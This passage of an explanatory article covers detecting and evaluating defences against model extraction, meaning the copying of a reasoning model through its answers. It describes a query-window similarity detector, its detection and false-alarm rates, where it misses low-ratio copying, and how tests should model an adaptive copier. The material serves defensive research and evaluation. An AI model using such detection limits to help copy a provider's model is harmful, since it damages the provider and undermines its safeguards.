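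Defenders can also stop treating each answer separately. Javaheri and colleagues think defences that look at whole batches of queries are more promising, because a request for a proof looks the same whether it comes from a mathematician or a copier. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare a window of 1,500 queries with past honest traffic. They turn each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compute

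average similarity within the window + average similarity within honest traffic − 2 × average similarity between the two

The result is close to zero when both sets of queries have the same distribution, and it grows as they diverge. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing batches of honest queries with one another, so it needs no examples of copying. In tests on 14 pairings of copying and honest queries, the method detected every window that contained only copying queries. It detected 94% of windows when copying queries made up a tenth of the traffic and 59% when they made up a twentieth, and it raised false alarms on 0.3% of honest windows.

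Even that low rate could be a problem if copying is rare. If one window in a thousand consists of copying, about three windows of honest traffic will set off the alarm for every window of copying that does. In most of the tests, the honest queries also came from a single research collection, such as film reviews or news articles, and real traffic is far more varied. An alarm is therefore a better reason to investigate a group of accounts, or to start altering their answers, than to close them immediately.

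### What a fair test must specify

A fair test must specify the copier's query budget, data budget and interface profile. Libon and colleagues recommend basing the budgets on what a real copier could afford compared with the next-best way of getting a similar model, not on the size of a convenient set of test problems. They also recommend reporting results for several kinds of copier and repeating the test whenever the provider changes its interface.

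The test must also define what the copier does with the answers. At a minimum, the copier should clean the text and favour the most useful answers, since neither step needs another request. If the task has checkable answers, the copier should then train the copy with reinforcement learning, and the test description should include the method, the problems and the amount of training.

After that training, the defended copy needs to be compared with two other models. Comparing it with an undefended copy that received the same further training shows how much damage remains. It also needs to be compared with a model that had the further training but never copied, because otherwise it's impossible to tell whether the defence failed or there was nothing to gain from copying, as in the Qwen experiment. Each comparison needs several runs, because the differences that matter are often only a few points.

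Allouah and colleagues ask researchers to report the adaptive copy's accuracy together with the defense's effects on the company's own service, measured by the time needed to generate answers and the quality of the reasoning that customers read.

Reinforcement learning on large models may be too expensive for many research groups. Kang and colleagues found two cheaper measurements that predict its outcome better than ordinary accuracy does: the copy's loss on worked solutions it has not seen, and the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. If a defence lowers the copy's accuracy on the first attempt but not the share of problems it can solve in, say, 64 attempts, further training will probably undo much of the damage.
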